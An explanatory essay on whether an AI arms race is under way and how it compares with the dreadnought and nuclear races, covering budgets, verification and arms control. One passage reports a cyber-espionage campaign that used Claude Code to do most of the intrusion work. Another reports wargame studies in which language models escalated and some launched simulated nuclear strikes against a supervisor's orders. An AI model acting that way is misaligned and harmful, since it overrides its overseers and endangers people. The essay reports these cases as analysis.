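# How an all-out AI arms race could unfold, and why its outcome is hard to foresee

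## What is an all-out AI arms race, and is one under way?

An AI arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military strength based on artificial intelligence, each speeding up because the other does. The phrase spread after 2015, when AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if one major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global race would be "virtually inevitable". It is now used by some officials to ask for money and by campaigners to ask for restraint. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that the phrase did not fit the facts at all. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the phrase to mean different things.

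An all-out race is the extreme case, in which the rivals put military advantage before cost, safety, law and agreement.

### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. Much of it is decision support, in which software finds targets, ranks options or drafts plans, and a human decides. One example is the Maven system, which US forces used to find targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

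An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensor detects a radar signal, then dives into the source, and no person chooses the particular radar. The Harpy contains very little AI by present standards. Many of the drones in the news from Ukraine are not autonomous weapons, because a human pilots them using a video feed. Counting a budget line for "drones" or "autonomy" as AI spending therefore overstates that spending, since a good deal of the money pays for airframes, engines and explosives.

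The third use is in cyber operations, meaning spying and sabotage through computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes an operation by a group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product that Anthropic had built for programmers, against about thirty companies and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the remaining work, including finding weak points, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

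### Three competitions under one name

The Claude Code case shows why "AI race" is hard to define. A Chinese group gained an offensive capability from an American company's civilian product without anyone having built a weapon.

States are competing to build weapons that contain AI, and only this competition is literally an arms race. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They sell mainly to civilians and would keep spending even if armed forces lost interest. Armed forces are also competing to make good use of AI, whoever made it, which requires buying it quickly, training people to use it and changing how units fight.

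A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. The United States is home to leading AI companies, yet the Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* of a "lagging pace" in buying innovative technology and of slow, incomplete use of lessons from modern battlefields. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew a similar conclusion from Ukraine, telling an audience of officers that no single type of drone wins wars and that a system built to adapt is what counts (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

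Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have uses everywhere, and he expects the larger gains in national power to come from the civilian economy. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's rose by 7%. In 1790 China made a larger share of the world's manufactured goods than Europe, but by 1900 Europe made 62% and China 6%, and European military dominance followed. If AI works in the same way, a state could lose a race in AI weapons and still win the economic competition, which matters most, and counting each side's drones would do little to predict this.

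### How to tell a race from ordinary rivalry

States improve their militaries all the time, usually with a rival in mind. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test to distinguish this from an arms race in "Arms Races and Escalation" (1979). Two or more states must raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, and they must do so because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures such as lobbying or the wish for jobs. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on one another.

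Scharre, citing Wallace, says military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in an arms race, and sometimes by 20 or 25%. At 4.5% a year, a budget doubles in about sixteen years. At 10% it doubles in just over seven, and at 25% in about three. Paul Diehl, who re-examined Wallace's work in 1983, used a threshold of 8% annual growth in both states for three consecutive years. Some definitions set no number, though most include growth that is faster than normal.

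A security dilemma is a broader and more common condition, and it requires no particular growth rate. It arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond. Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" gave the concept its standard form. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter that rival from attacking. The harm comes from the rival's response, which may leave both sides with the same military balance and less money for everything else, or with a worse kind of war. Germany developed poison gas before the First World War partly because it feared French work on such weapons, and both armies then suffered from gas without either gaining much by it.

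"All-out" describes what rivals are willing to give up, whereas Wallace's test measures only how fast their spending grows. A rich state might raise its defence budget by 20% a year and still test every weapon thoroughly and keep its treaties, while a poorer one might drop every safety check without increasing its budget. Spending growth alone therefore cannot show whether a race is all-out, and the evidence on cost, safety, law and agreements has to be examined separately.

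### The verdict of 2021

Scharre applied Wallace's test and found that military AI failed it on spending, though he accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on comparable strength and interdependent policy. The research service Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. Adding private investment would have raised the figure, but most of that investment had nothing to do with weapons.

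The argument has a gap because Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth in all military spending, while 0.7% is AI's share of that spending at one moment, and a small share can grow very fast. The figure does show that AI could not have been driving growth in the whole budget, because doubling the Pentagon's AI research in a single year would have raised total spending by only 0.7%. Scharre also wrote that the scale was too small "at least at present". He still saw danger in the competition, which he described as a security dilemma, and warned that the mere belief in a race could push armed forces into fielding systems before they had tested them.

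### The American request for 2027

Five years later, the sums are much larger. The Trump administration requested a defence budget of $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, puts the increase over the previous year at 44%, while other accounts put it at 42%. Both figures are far above Wallace's threshold.

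One part of the request bears directly on military AI. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a Pentagon office that works with manufacturers to test drones and the software that coordinates them. It received $225.9 million in 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for it in 2027, an increase of 24,070%. The percentage overstates the change, because the office was new and small and other parts of the Pentagon were already paying for autonomous systems. The dollar amount is a better measure. If Congress had granted it, this one office would have added about 5% to total US defence spending, as much as Wallace estimates that spending grows in a normal year.

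The Pentagon sought $53.6 billion of the group's $54.6 billion, or 98%, through a separate reconciliation bill rather than the regular budget. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority instead of the sixty votes that most legislation needs to advance. The same bill was to carry $350 billion of the whole $1.5 trillion request. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, defended the choice by saying that reconciliation money stays available for longer, which suits technology that changes quickly, and that officials had used it for things they wanted to boost once. That last reason counts against reading the group's request as the start of a race, because Wallace and Diehl had in mind sustained growth, not a single surge.

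### What Congress did with it

Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the subcommittee on defence spending, said in June that there would be no further reconciliation bill. In July House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence instead of the $350 billion, and the House adopted the accompanying budget resolution by two votes. Mesa notes that the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, which the Republicans lost. President Trump then demanded the full $350 billion again. A week later House Republicans were saying that the Senate's plan could not pass the House without spending cuts (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, after which Republicans can no longer use reconciliation to bypass them.

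The regular budget has gone better for the Pentagon. In June the House Appropriations Committee released a defense bill worth about $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). Its Senate counterpart recommended $1.07 trillion, nearly the same total as the administration had requested for the activities the bill covers, but with about $92 billion more for areas such as munitions, drones and shipbuilding. The Senate committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. That $3 billion is thirteen times what the group had in 2026 but only about a twentieth of what the Pentagon wanted for it.

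None of this was law at the start of December. On 3 December, eight days before government funding was due to run out, Senate leaders were preparing to combine a stopgap spending measure with the annual defence policy bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, described the full-year defence budget as an open question.

A rise of 42 to 44% to $1.5 trillion implies a 2026 total of about $1.05 trillion. The possible outcomes for 2027 below show the effect on Wallace's test. The lowest comes from a set of alternative budgets by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute, which Rainey (2026) describes in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*.

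| Outcome for 2027 | Total | Growth over 2026, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | $1.50 trillion | about 43% |
| Regular request plus the House framework's $60 billion | $1.21 trillion | about 15% |
| Regular request alone | $1.15 trillion | just under 10% |
| Lowest of the institute's four options | $1.05 trillion | none |

So the American half of the test could come out either way, and the choice of baseline matters too. The 2026 total included one-off money from a 2025 reconciliation law. Without that money, regular defence appropriations rise from roughly $900 billion to $1.15 trillion, well over 20%, even if no new reconciliation bill passes. But Wallace wrote about outlays, the money governments have actually spent, and Congress votes only permission to spend. The Senate Appropriations Committee observed that almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed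 just half of its money from it. Actual spending will therefore rise more smoothly than the budget totals.

The committee also put its recommended budget at 3.22% of the national economy, substantially below the Cold War average. It used this comparison to argue for more spending, but the low share is also a sign that the United States is far from straining its economy for military ends.

### A command without a budget, and a programme that fell short

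On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the US armed forces' scattered drone efforts. It would have some of the powers of a separate service, including a say in what to buy. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a command for robotic warfare into its draft of the defence policy bill, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

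By December the command consisted of a planning team and a timetable. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. A new command of this kind needs a law. If Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memorandum. The start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

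An earlier programme, Replicator, is a reason to discount announcements of this sort. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within eighteen to twenty-four months, mainly to offset China's larger numbers in the western Pacific. After two years it had received hundreds. Some models were unreliable, others cost too much or were produced too slowly, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could direct drones from different makers together. The autonomous warfare group then absorbed the programme. Replicator had about $1 billion over two years, but its troubles had as much to do with engineering and manufacturing as with money, so spending fifty times as much in one year might not have increased the number of drones proportionally.

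### China

China publishes much less than the United States, so the comparison between them is uneven. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025 and by 7.0% in 2026, when it reached about 1.9 trillion yuan (about $275 billion). With Chinese inflation close to zero, real growth has been about the same. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate, but slower than his racing rate and a little below Diehl's 8%. Official growth was above 10% in nearly every year from 1989 to 2015, when the Chinese economy was expanding quickly and few people spoke of an arms race. The official budget shows no jump that matches the growth of American interest in autonomous weapons.

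China's published defense budget omits some military spending. In its 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the US Defense Department estimated that true spending was 40 to 90% above the published budget. That would make China a closer rival to the United States, but it would mean faster growth only if the unpublished part has been growing faster than the published part, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

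The best evidence on AI spending specifically comes from purchasing records. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state defence firms awarded in 2020. They estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, just under 1% of their official budget. Scharre's figure for the United States in the same year was 0.7%. Both numbers are rough and rest on different definitions of AI, but they suggest that the two militaries were dabbling in AI to about the same degree. No public estimate of equal quality covers 2026.

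China's intentions are easier to document than its spending. Its armed forces have worked for years towards what their theorists call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout command, intelligence and weapons. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces and of the means to counter them. Xi Jinping, who heads the party and the commission that commands the armed forces, raised these systems again in instructions to the military in 2026. Officers' careers depend on carrying out such guidance, so it should be taken seriously as a statement of priorities, but it doesn't show whether the resulting systems work.

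The weapons China puts on display are not necessarily in service. At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the military showed large uncrewed submarines, uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly beside crewed fighters, and four-legged robots. Observers could see their size and shape, but not how many exist, how good the software is or whether any unit has trained with them. The list of systems in regular service is shorter and more conventional. Reconnaissance and strike drones such as the BZK-005 and the TB-001 fly near Japan and Taiwan often enough for the Japanese defence ministry to publish their tracks, and people on the ground apparently direct them. China has not fought a war since 1979, so there is no combat record to check the displays against. Congress and reporters investigated how far American programmes fell short of their promises, but a Chinese counterpart to Replicator could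 fail without anyone abroad finding out.

### Russia and Ukraine

The fastest military adaptation is happening outside these two countries, in Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Both sides have fielded drones that can stay locked on a target by themselves near the end of the flight, after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Here each side is clearly responding to the other, as jamming leads to autonomy and autonomy leads to new defences.

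Spending has risen accordingly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russian military expenditure grew by 38% in 2024, and that Ukraine's equalled 34% of its GDP. But these countries are already at war, and Wallace's test is for a build-up between rivals who may or may not end up fighting. Ukraine matters to the larger competition because the great powers study it. Hegseth gave it as his example when he announced the new command.

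### Race or rhetoric?

Those who think the race is real can point out that military spending on AI is less of an objection than it was when Scharre raised it in 2021. The Pentagon then spent less than 1% of its budget on AI research. In 2026 it asked for more than ten times that amount for a single office working on autonomous warfare, and even the Senate committee's $3 billion would be an enormous increase for that office. The two largest military powers have both declared unmanned and intelligent systems a priority, and each names the other or plainly has it in mind. Those who think the race is real can also argue that budgets are the wrong measure, since software is easy to copy and private companies fund much of the relevant research. Scharre himself accepted that "arms race" might suit a competition in speed, in the sense biologists use for predators and prey that evolve against each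 other.

Some developments since 2021 have strengthened the sceptical case, while others have weakened it. Most of the large American figure is a request that Congress has so far declined to fund. Much of the $1.5 trillion has little to do with AI. It includes $47 billion to expand munitions production after the war with Iran ran down stocks, and more than $48 billion for critical minerals. The growth in spending also has mixed causes, and Wallace excluded growth that comes from domestic forces. Vincent reported that when Hegseth set up a project on the future of warfare alongside the new command, two of its three co-directors were Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of Anduril. Both men lead companies that sell technology to the Pentagon. Their view of the threat may still be right, but their commercial interest is the kind of domestic pressure that Wallace wanted to separate from pressure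 by a rival.

The United States and China meet the test's conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policy more clearly than they did in 2021. They partly meet the condition of mutual reaction. The United States launched Replicator in response to China's advantage in numbers, but much of its 2027 spending surge is a response to Iran and Ukraine. They do not meet the condition of simultaneous abnormal growth. American spending growth may exceed 10% for a year, depending on votes still to come, but Chinese growth has stayed below that for a decade. Spending on military AI alone has probably been growing fast enough for an arms race in the United States, and perhaps in China, though nobody outside the Chinese government has the figures to confirm this for China. "Security dilemma" is the safer description, but there is a real possibility that it will become a race by Wallace's standard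 if the American surge becomes permanent and China responds.

The race is further from being all-out. Cost still limits it. The Republicans who blocked the $350 billion belong to the president's own party, and several told Santaliz that they objected to adding to the debt. Law also limits it to a degree, since the Pentagon is still seeking a statute for its new command, and the spending deal under discussion in December could bar money for offensive operations against Iran. Safety concerns and international agreements seem to limit it less. The Pentagon has told its staff that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect safety, and years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty. Outsiders can hardly judge how the Chinese military weighs speed against testing, so American planners have to guess when they decide how much testing they have time for themselves.

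## How would it differ from the races in battleships and nuclear weapons?

American and Chinese planners have to guess at each other's military AI. Before 1914, British and German admirals could count each other's battleships in the shipyards, and from the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile sites from space. People often use these two races to predict how an AI race would go.

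### The battleship race

In 1898 Germany began building a fleet that it hoped would reach two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted a fleet that could inflict crippling losses on the Royal Navy even if it lost, so that Britain would have to treat Germany as an equal. The race sped up after Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could start again almost level. German law provided for three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908, as Dirk Bönker recounts in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

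History Learning Site gives these yearly figures for battleships of the new type. They leave out battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour.

| | 1906 | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 | 1914 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 29 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 17 |

Dreadnought cost about £1.8 million, and Britain's yearly naval budget rose from about £31 million in 1907 to more than £51 million in 1914. After a public panic in 1909, the British government agreed to start building up to eight ships within about a year. It paid for them with new taxes, which led to a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. Germany could not do the same because its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, its parliament resisted new taxes, and it also had to pay for a very large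 army. When Russia expanded its army, Germany shifted money back to its own land forces.

Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnoughts and Germany with 26, counting battlecruisers and ships still under construction. The German total was 58% of the British one, not very far below Tirpitz's target of two-thirds, but Britain had made none of the concessions he wanted. Talks had failed too. In 1912 Germany offered to accept British superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain saw no reason to promise neutrality in return for a superiority it already had. Bönker thinks the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it added to the hostility that made war easier to choose.

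### The nuclear race and the missile gap

The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, according to figures the US government later released. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, estimates that the Soviet stockpile peaked at about 40,000 in 1986.

For several years many Americans believed they were losing the nuclear arms race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his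 1960 campaign for president.

In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers in a secret report, the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the number at about 50. Even the low figure may have been too high. According to a later estimate, also published by the State Department, the Soviet Union deployed its first-generation missile on only four launchers, all at one complex. The United States had several dozen missiles in September 1961, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

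*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history written for the CIA by Joan Bird and John Bird, blames the mistaken American estimates on Soviet secrecy and bluff, sparse intelligence and biased analysis, along with real Soviet success in testing. Photographs from U-2 spy planes and then from Corona satellites corrected the error. By then Sputnik and the Soviet missile tests had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen weapons programmes at once. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that American guesses had been far off and that the country had built things it did not need.

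The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties once each could see what weapons the other had. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers and limited missile defences. In 1987 they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and from 1991 they cut long-range weapons. The United States and Russia together now hold about 10,000 warheads, down from more than 60,000. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) credits such agreements with removing the weapons that made both sides most nervous. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

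### Why outsiders could follow these races

Only a handful of shipyards could build dreadnoughts, and only governments bought them. Each ship took about two years to build, which gave rivals time to respond. Missiles also came from a few large state programmes and stood where cameras could find them, and nuclear tests showed what the warheads would do.

Officials still made mistakes about battleships. After a shipyard in Danzig asked for a contract early to avoid laying off workers, the British naval attaché in Berlin wrongly reported in 1908 that Germany was secretly building an extra battleship. Admirals also misjudged what the ships would be useful for. The German battle fleet fought the British one in a single major battle, at Jutland in 1916, which was indecisive. German submarines came much closer to cutting off Britain's food.

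James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, accepts that counting ships or bombs showed who had more but never proved that a country could use them well. For AI, he argues, there are so many statistics and so little agreement about which ones matter that people can support any story by choosing among them. This is one of his reasons for wanting to drop the phrase "arms race". But his argument covers the whole competition in AI, and some parts of that competition are much easier to observe than others.

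### Can outsiders count AI?

A visitor to a data centre can count its chips but cannot see how capable its models are. Two owners with identical chips may have very different models because one has better training methods or data. Either could also keep its best model secret. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting", and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They fear that two states might go to war, each expecting to win, or that one might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems.

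Multiple-warhead missiles posed much the same problem. From 1970 the United States fielded missiles with three warheads each, and some later Soviet missiles carried ten. A satellite photograph of a silo looked the same however many warheads the missile inside carried. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but left both sides free to add warheads. Negotiators later dealt with this through counting rules, which assigned a set number of warheads to every missile of a given type. New START went further and let inspectors check how many warheads a particular missile carried.

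The computing behind AI is also easier to count than warheads were. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, which the research group Epoch AI uses to estimate their capacity. So a rival can estimate how much computing a country has, but can only guess how much military strength that computing provides. The missile gap was an error about launch pads that better photographs could correct, but photographs can't show how good a model is.

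### Private companies and civilian customers

Private firms built some of Britain's battleships, but they had few customers other than governments. If the British government had stopped ordering dreadnoughts, the yards would have stopped building them. AI companies do not depend on military orders, because they earn most of their money from other customers. A treaty would therefore have to restrain businesses that never agreed to it. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three main differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it advances faster than diplomats can negotiate.

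Biology and chemistry have long had the same problem. The same fermenters can grow vaccines or anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme behind a nominally civilian organisation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has worked better. It requires governments to declare certain private chemical plants and open them to international inspectors, so commercial ownership alone does not rule out verification. But the inspectors look for substances on agreed lists, and no one has a comparable list for AI.

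### Copying, theft and updates

A country that steals the plans for a battleship still has to build the ship. A trained AI model, however, is a file of numbers known as its weights, so a thief who copies the file has the model itself. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The closest precedent for stealing a frontier model is the espionage of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists copied the design but did not test it until August 1949, largely because they first had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole a frontier model would need chips to run it, and many more to serve a whole army, but could buy or rent at least some of them within days. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts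 expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

Software updates may cause more trouble for treaties than theft does. A navy needed years to replace a class of ships, so what rivals learned from an inspection stayed useful for a long time. An air force can send new software to thousands of drones overnight. What inspectors had learned about the old version would then be out of date, even though the drones would look the same.

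### One drone, two kinds of weapon

A small attack drone has a camera, a processor, motors and a warhead. Its software may send the video to a pilot, or compare it with stored patterns to pick a target. The second program makes the drone an autonomous weapon, although every physical part may be identical. Even a radio link is weak evidence that a person chooses the targets, because the drone might use it only to report what it has hit.

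Inspectors have dealt with outwardly identical weapons before. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons with a detector, because the missiles' warheads were arranged differently. A program gives off no radiation, and inspectors who read it would have to trust the owner not to replace it after they left.

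States could adopt a counting rule like those that worked for missiles, and treat every drone of a model as autonomous once anyone had tested that model with autonomous targeting. This might help, but the rule would soon cover most of the drones that armies want to keep, because suitable software could run on almost any drone with a camera and a good processor.

### Skill and data

The same software can be useful to one army and nearly useless to another. A targeting program trained on tanks in summer fields may miss tanks under snow or netting. An army that collects fresh video from the front and retrains its software every week will do better than one that bought more copies but never updated them. Lewis makes a related complaint that people jump from better technology to greater power without considering the difficult steps in between.

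Battleships depended on skill too. At Jutland the British had more ships and bigger guns but lost more ships and more than twice as many men. Three of their battlecruisers blew up, partly because crews had left safety doors open and stacked explosive charges to fire faster. Nobody could have learned about these practices from a list of ships. So this difference is one of degree. Weapon counts still matter in an AI arms race, because an army that runs out of drones gains nothing from good software, but they go out of date faster as a guide to strength.

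### Weapons that surprise their owners

Engineers train a modern model on examples and rewards, rather than writing most of its behaviour line by line, and then test it to find out what it does. A model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation no one thought to try. In a 2024 experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in a simulated world, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The models in both experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and their simulated decisions had no real consequences, but the experiments show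 that a model can take a drastic step that neither its maker nor its user asked for.

Nuclear weapons have also surprised their makers. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's materials. The fallout fatally poisoned a Japanese fisherman outside the danger zone. But once the scientists understood the reaction, they could allow for it in every later bomb. Fixing one bad behaviour in a trained AI model gives less assurance about others, and the next version may behave differently again. In the extreme case, humans would lose control of AI more intelligent than themselves. Rendall and colleagues consider this the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have.

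### When arms control works

How easily states can observe a weapon also affects whether they can agree to limit it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have limited some of these technologies and not others. They explain the pattern with two scales.

The first scale is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, a cheat can hide in plain sight, and a treaty needs close inspection to catch violations. The second scale is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one weapon will also see military and commercial secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. States can cope with one of these problems at a time:

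- *Easy to tell apart, few uses.* Long-range missiles after about 1970 are the main example. Satellites were enough to check the first agreements.
- *Easy to tell apart, many uses.* Warships are in this group. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because a battleship under construction does not look like a cargo ship.
- *Hard to tell apart, few uses.* Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also do it for bombs. States accept inspectors there because the plants reveal little about the rest of their armed forces.
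- *Hard to tell apart, many uses.* Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". A treaty needs intrusive inspections that neither side can afford to allow.

Some of the best evidence for the theory is that missiles moved from one group to another. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and for weapons. The United States wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached agreement. Satellites moved in the opposite direction as they became more versatile and more common, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the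 American space shuttle as a weapon because a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and rated support for their theory strong in 23. The dead zone contains only five cases: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, and space technology since 1970. Five cases are a small basis for predicting failure, and motor vehicles are a weak case because there was little demand to ban them.

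Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems use the same chips and training methods, and any sign of their purpose is in the code. Switching from one use to the other can take minutes, as the spies who used Claude Code showed. AI is also spreading through every part of the economy and the armed forces, so few states would let a rival examine it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the problem would remain even if both sides wanted a deal.

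Their case is strong for AI as a whole but weaker for some parts of it. Their data excludes any technology that only forms part of a weapon or improves one, such as microprocessors, and much of military AI fits that description. Their prediction therefore extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. The history of missiles also shows that a technology can move away from the dead zone within a decade if its military form starts to look different from its civilian one. In AI, the best candidate for such a change is the very large computing site.

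### Checking limits on computing

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks. Several proposals would use this dependence on chips to limit the most powerful models, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium instead of looking for finished bombs.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 16 of them, the most allowed without monitoring, would need about five years to reach the training limit. To break the ban much sooner, a cheat would have to hide a much larger cluster.

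*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes a way to check what AI chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would compare them with the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If someone used 5% of a country's chips for a secret run, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, which reduces the risk to trade secrets. But the method works only if inspectors know about every chip and nobody has tampered with the fingerprints.

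Finding the chips is a separate task. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed having a chip answer signals from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A 2025 US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips.

These proposals would make large-scale training more like uranium enrichment, where military and civilian work look alike but happen at a limited number of sites. The comparison is imperfect because the same data centres also serve banks, hospitals and sometimes armed forces, which revives fears of spying. Better training methods would also let developers do more with the same computing, so any fixed limit would become less effective over time. Lewis doubts that chips are a choke point at all, since a country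 can combine many weaker ones or improve its software.

An even larger gap is that these checks would do almost nothing about small autonomous weapons. A drone that recognises tanks needs only a cheap processor and a modest amount of training, far below any proposed limit. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use them instead of whether they own them. One example is a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. States might learn of a violation only after it had done damage, but they would not need to inspect each other's code. Fujimoto and Benz also see a use for confidence-building measures, in which states tell each other about their systems without agreeing to limit them, but suspect it may be too early for more.

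| | Battleships | Nuclear missiles | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few shipyards with government orders | Large state programmes | Mostly companies with civilian customers |
| What outsiders can count | Ships, even under construction | Launchers by satellite, warheads with rules and inspectors | Large data centres and some chips, but not models or code |
| Time to add strength | About two years per ship | Years for a new missile | Years for a data centre, hours for a software update |
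| What a thief gains | Plans | Plans, but no uranium or plutonium | A working model, if the thief has chips |
| Value of numbers alone | Fair, though skill mattered | High | Low without good data and training |
| Unintended behaviour | Accidents | Accidents and errors in design | Also learned behaviour that no one planned |
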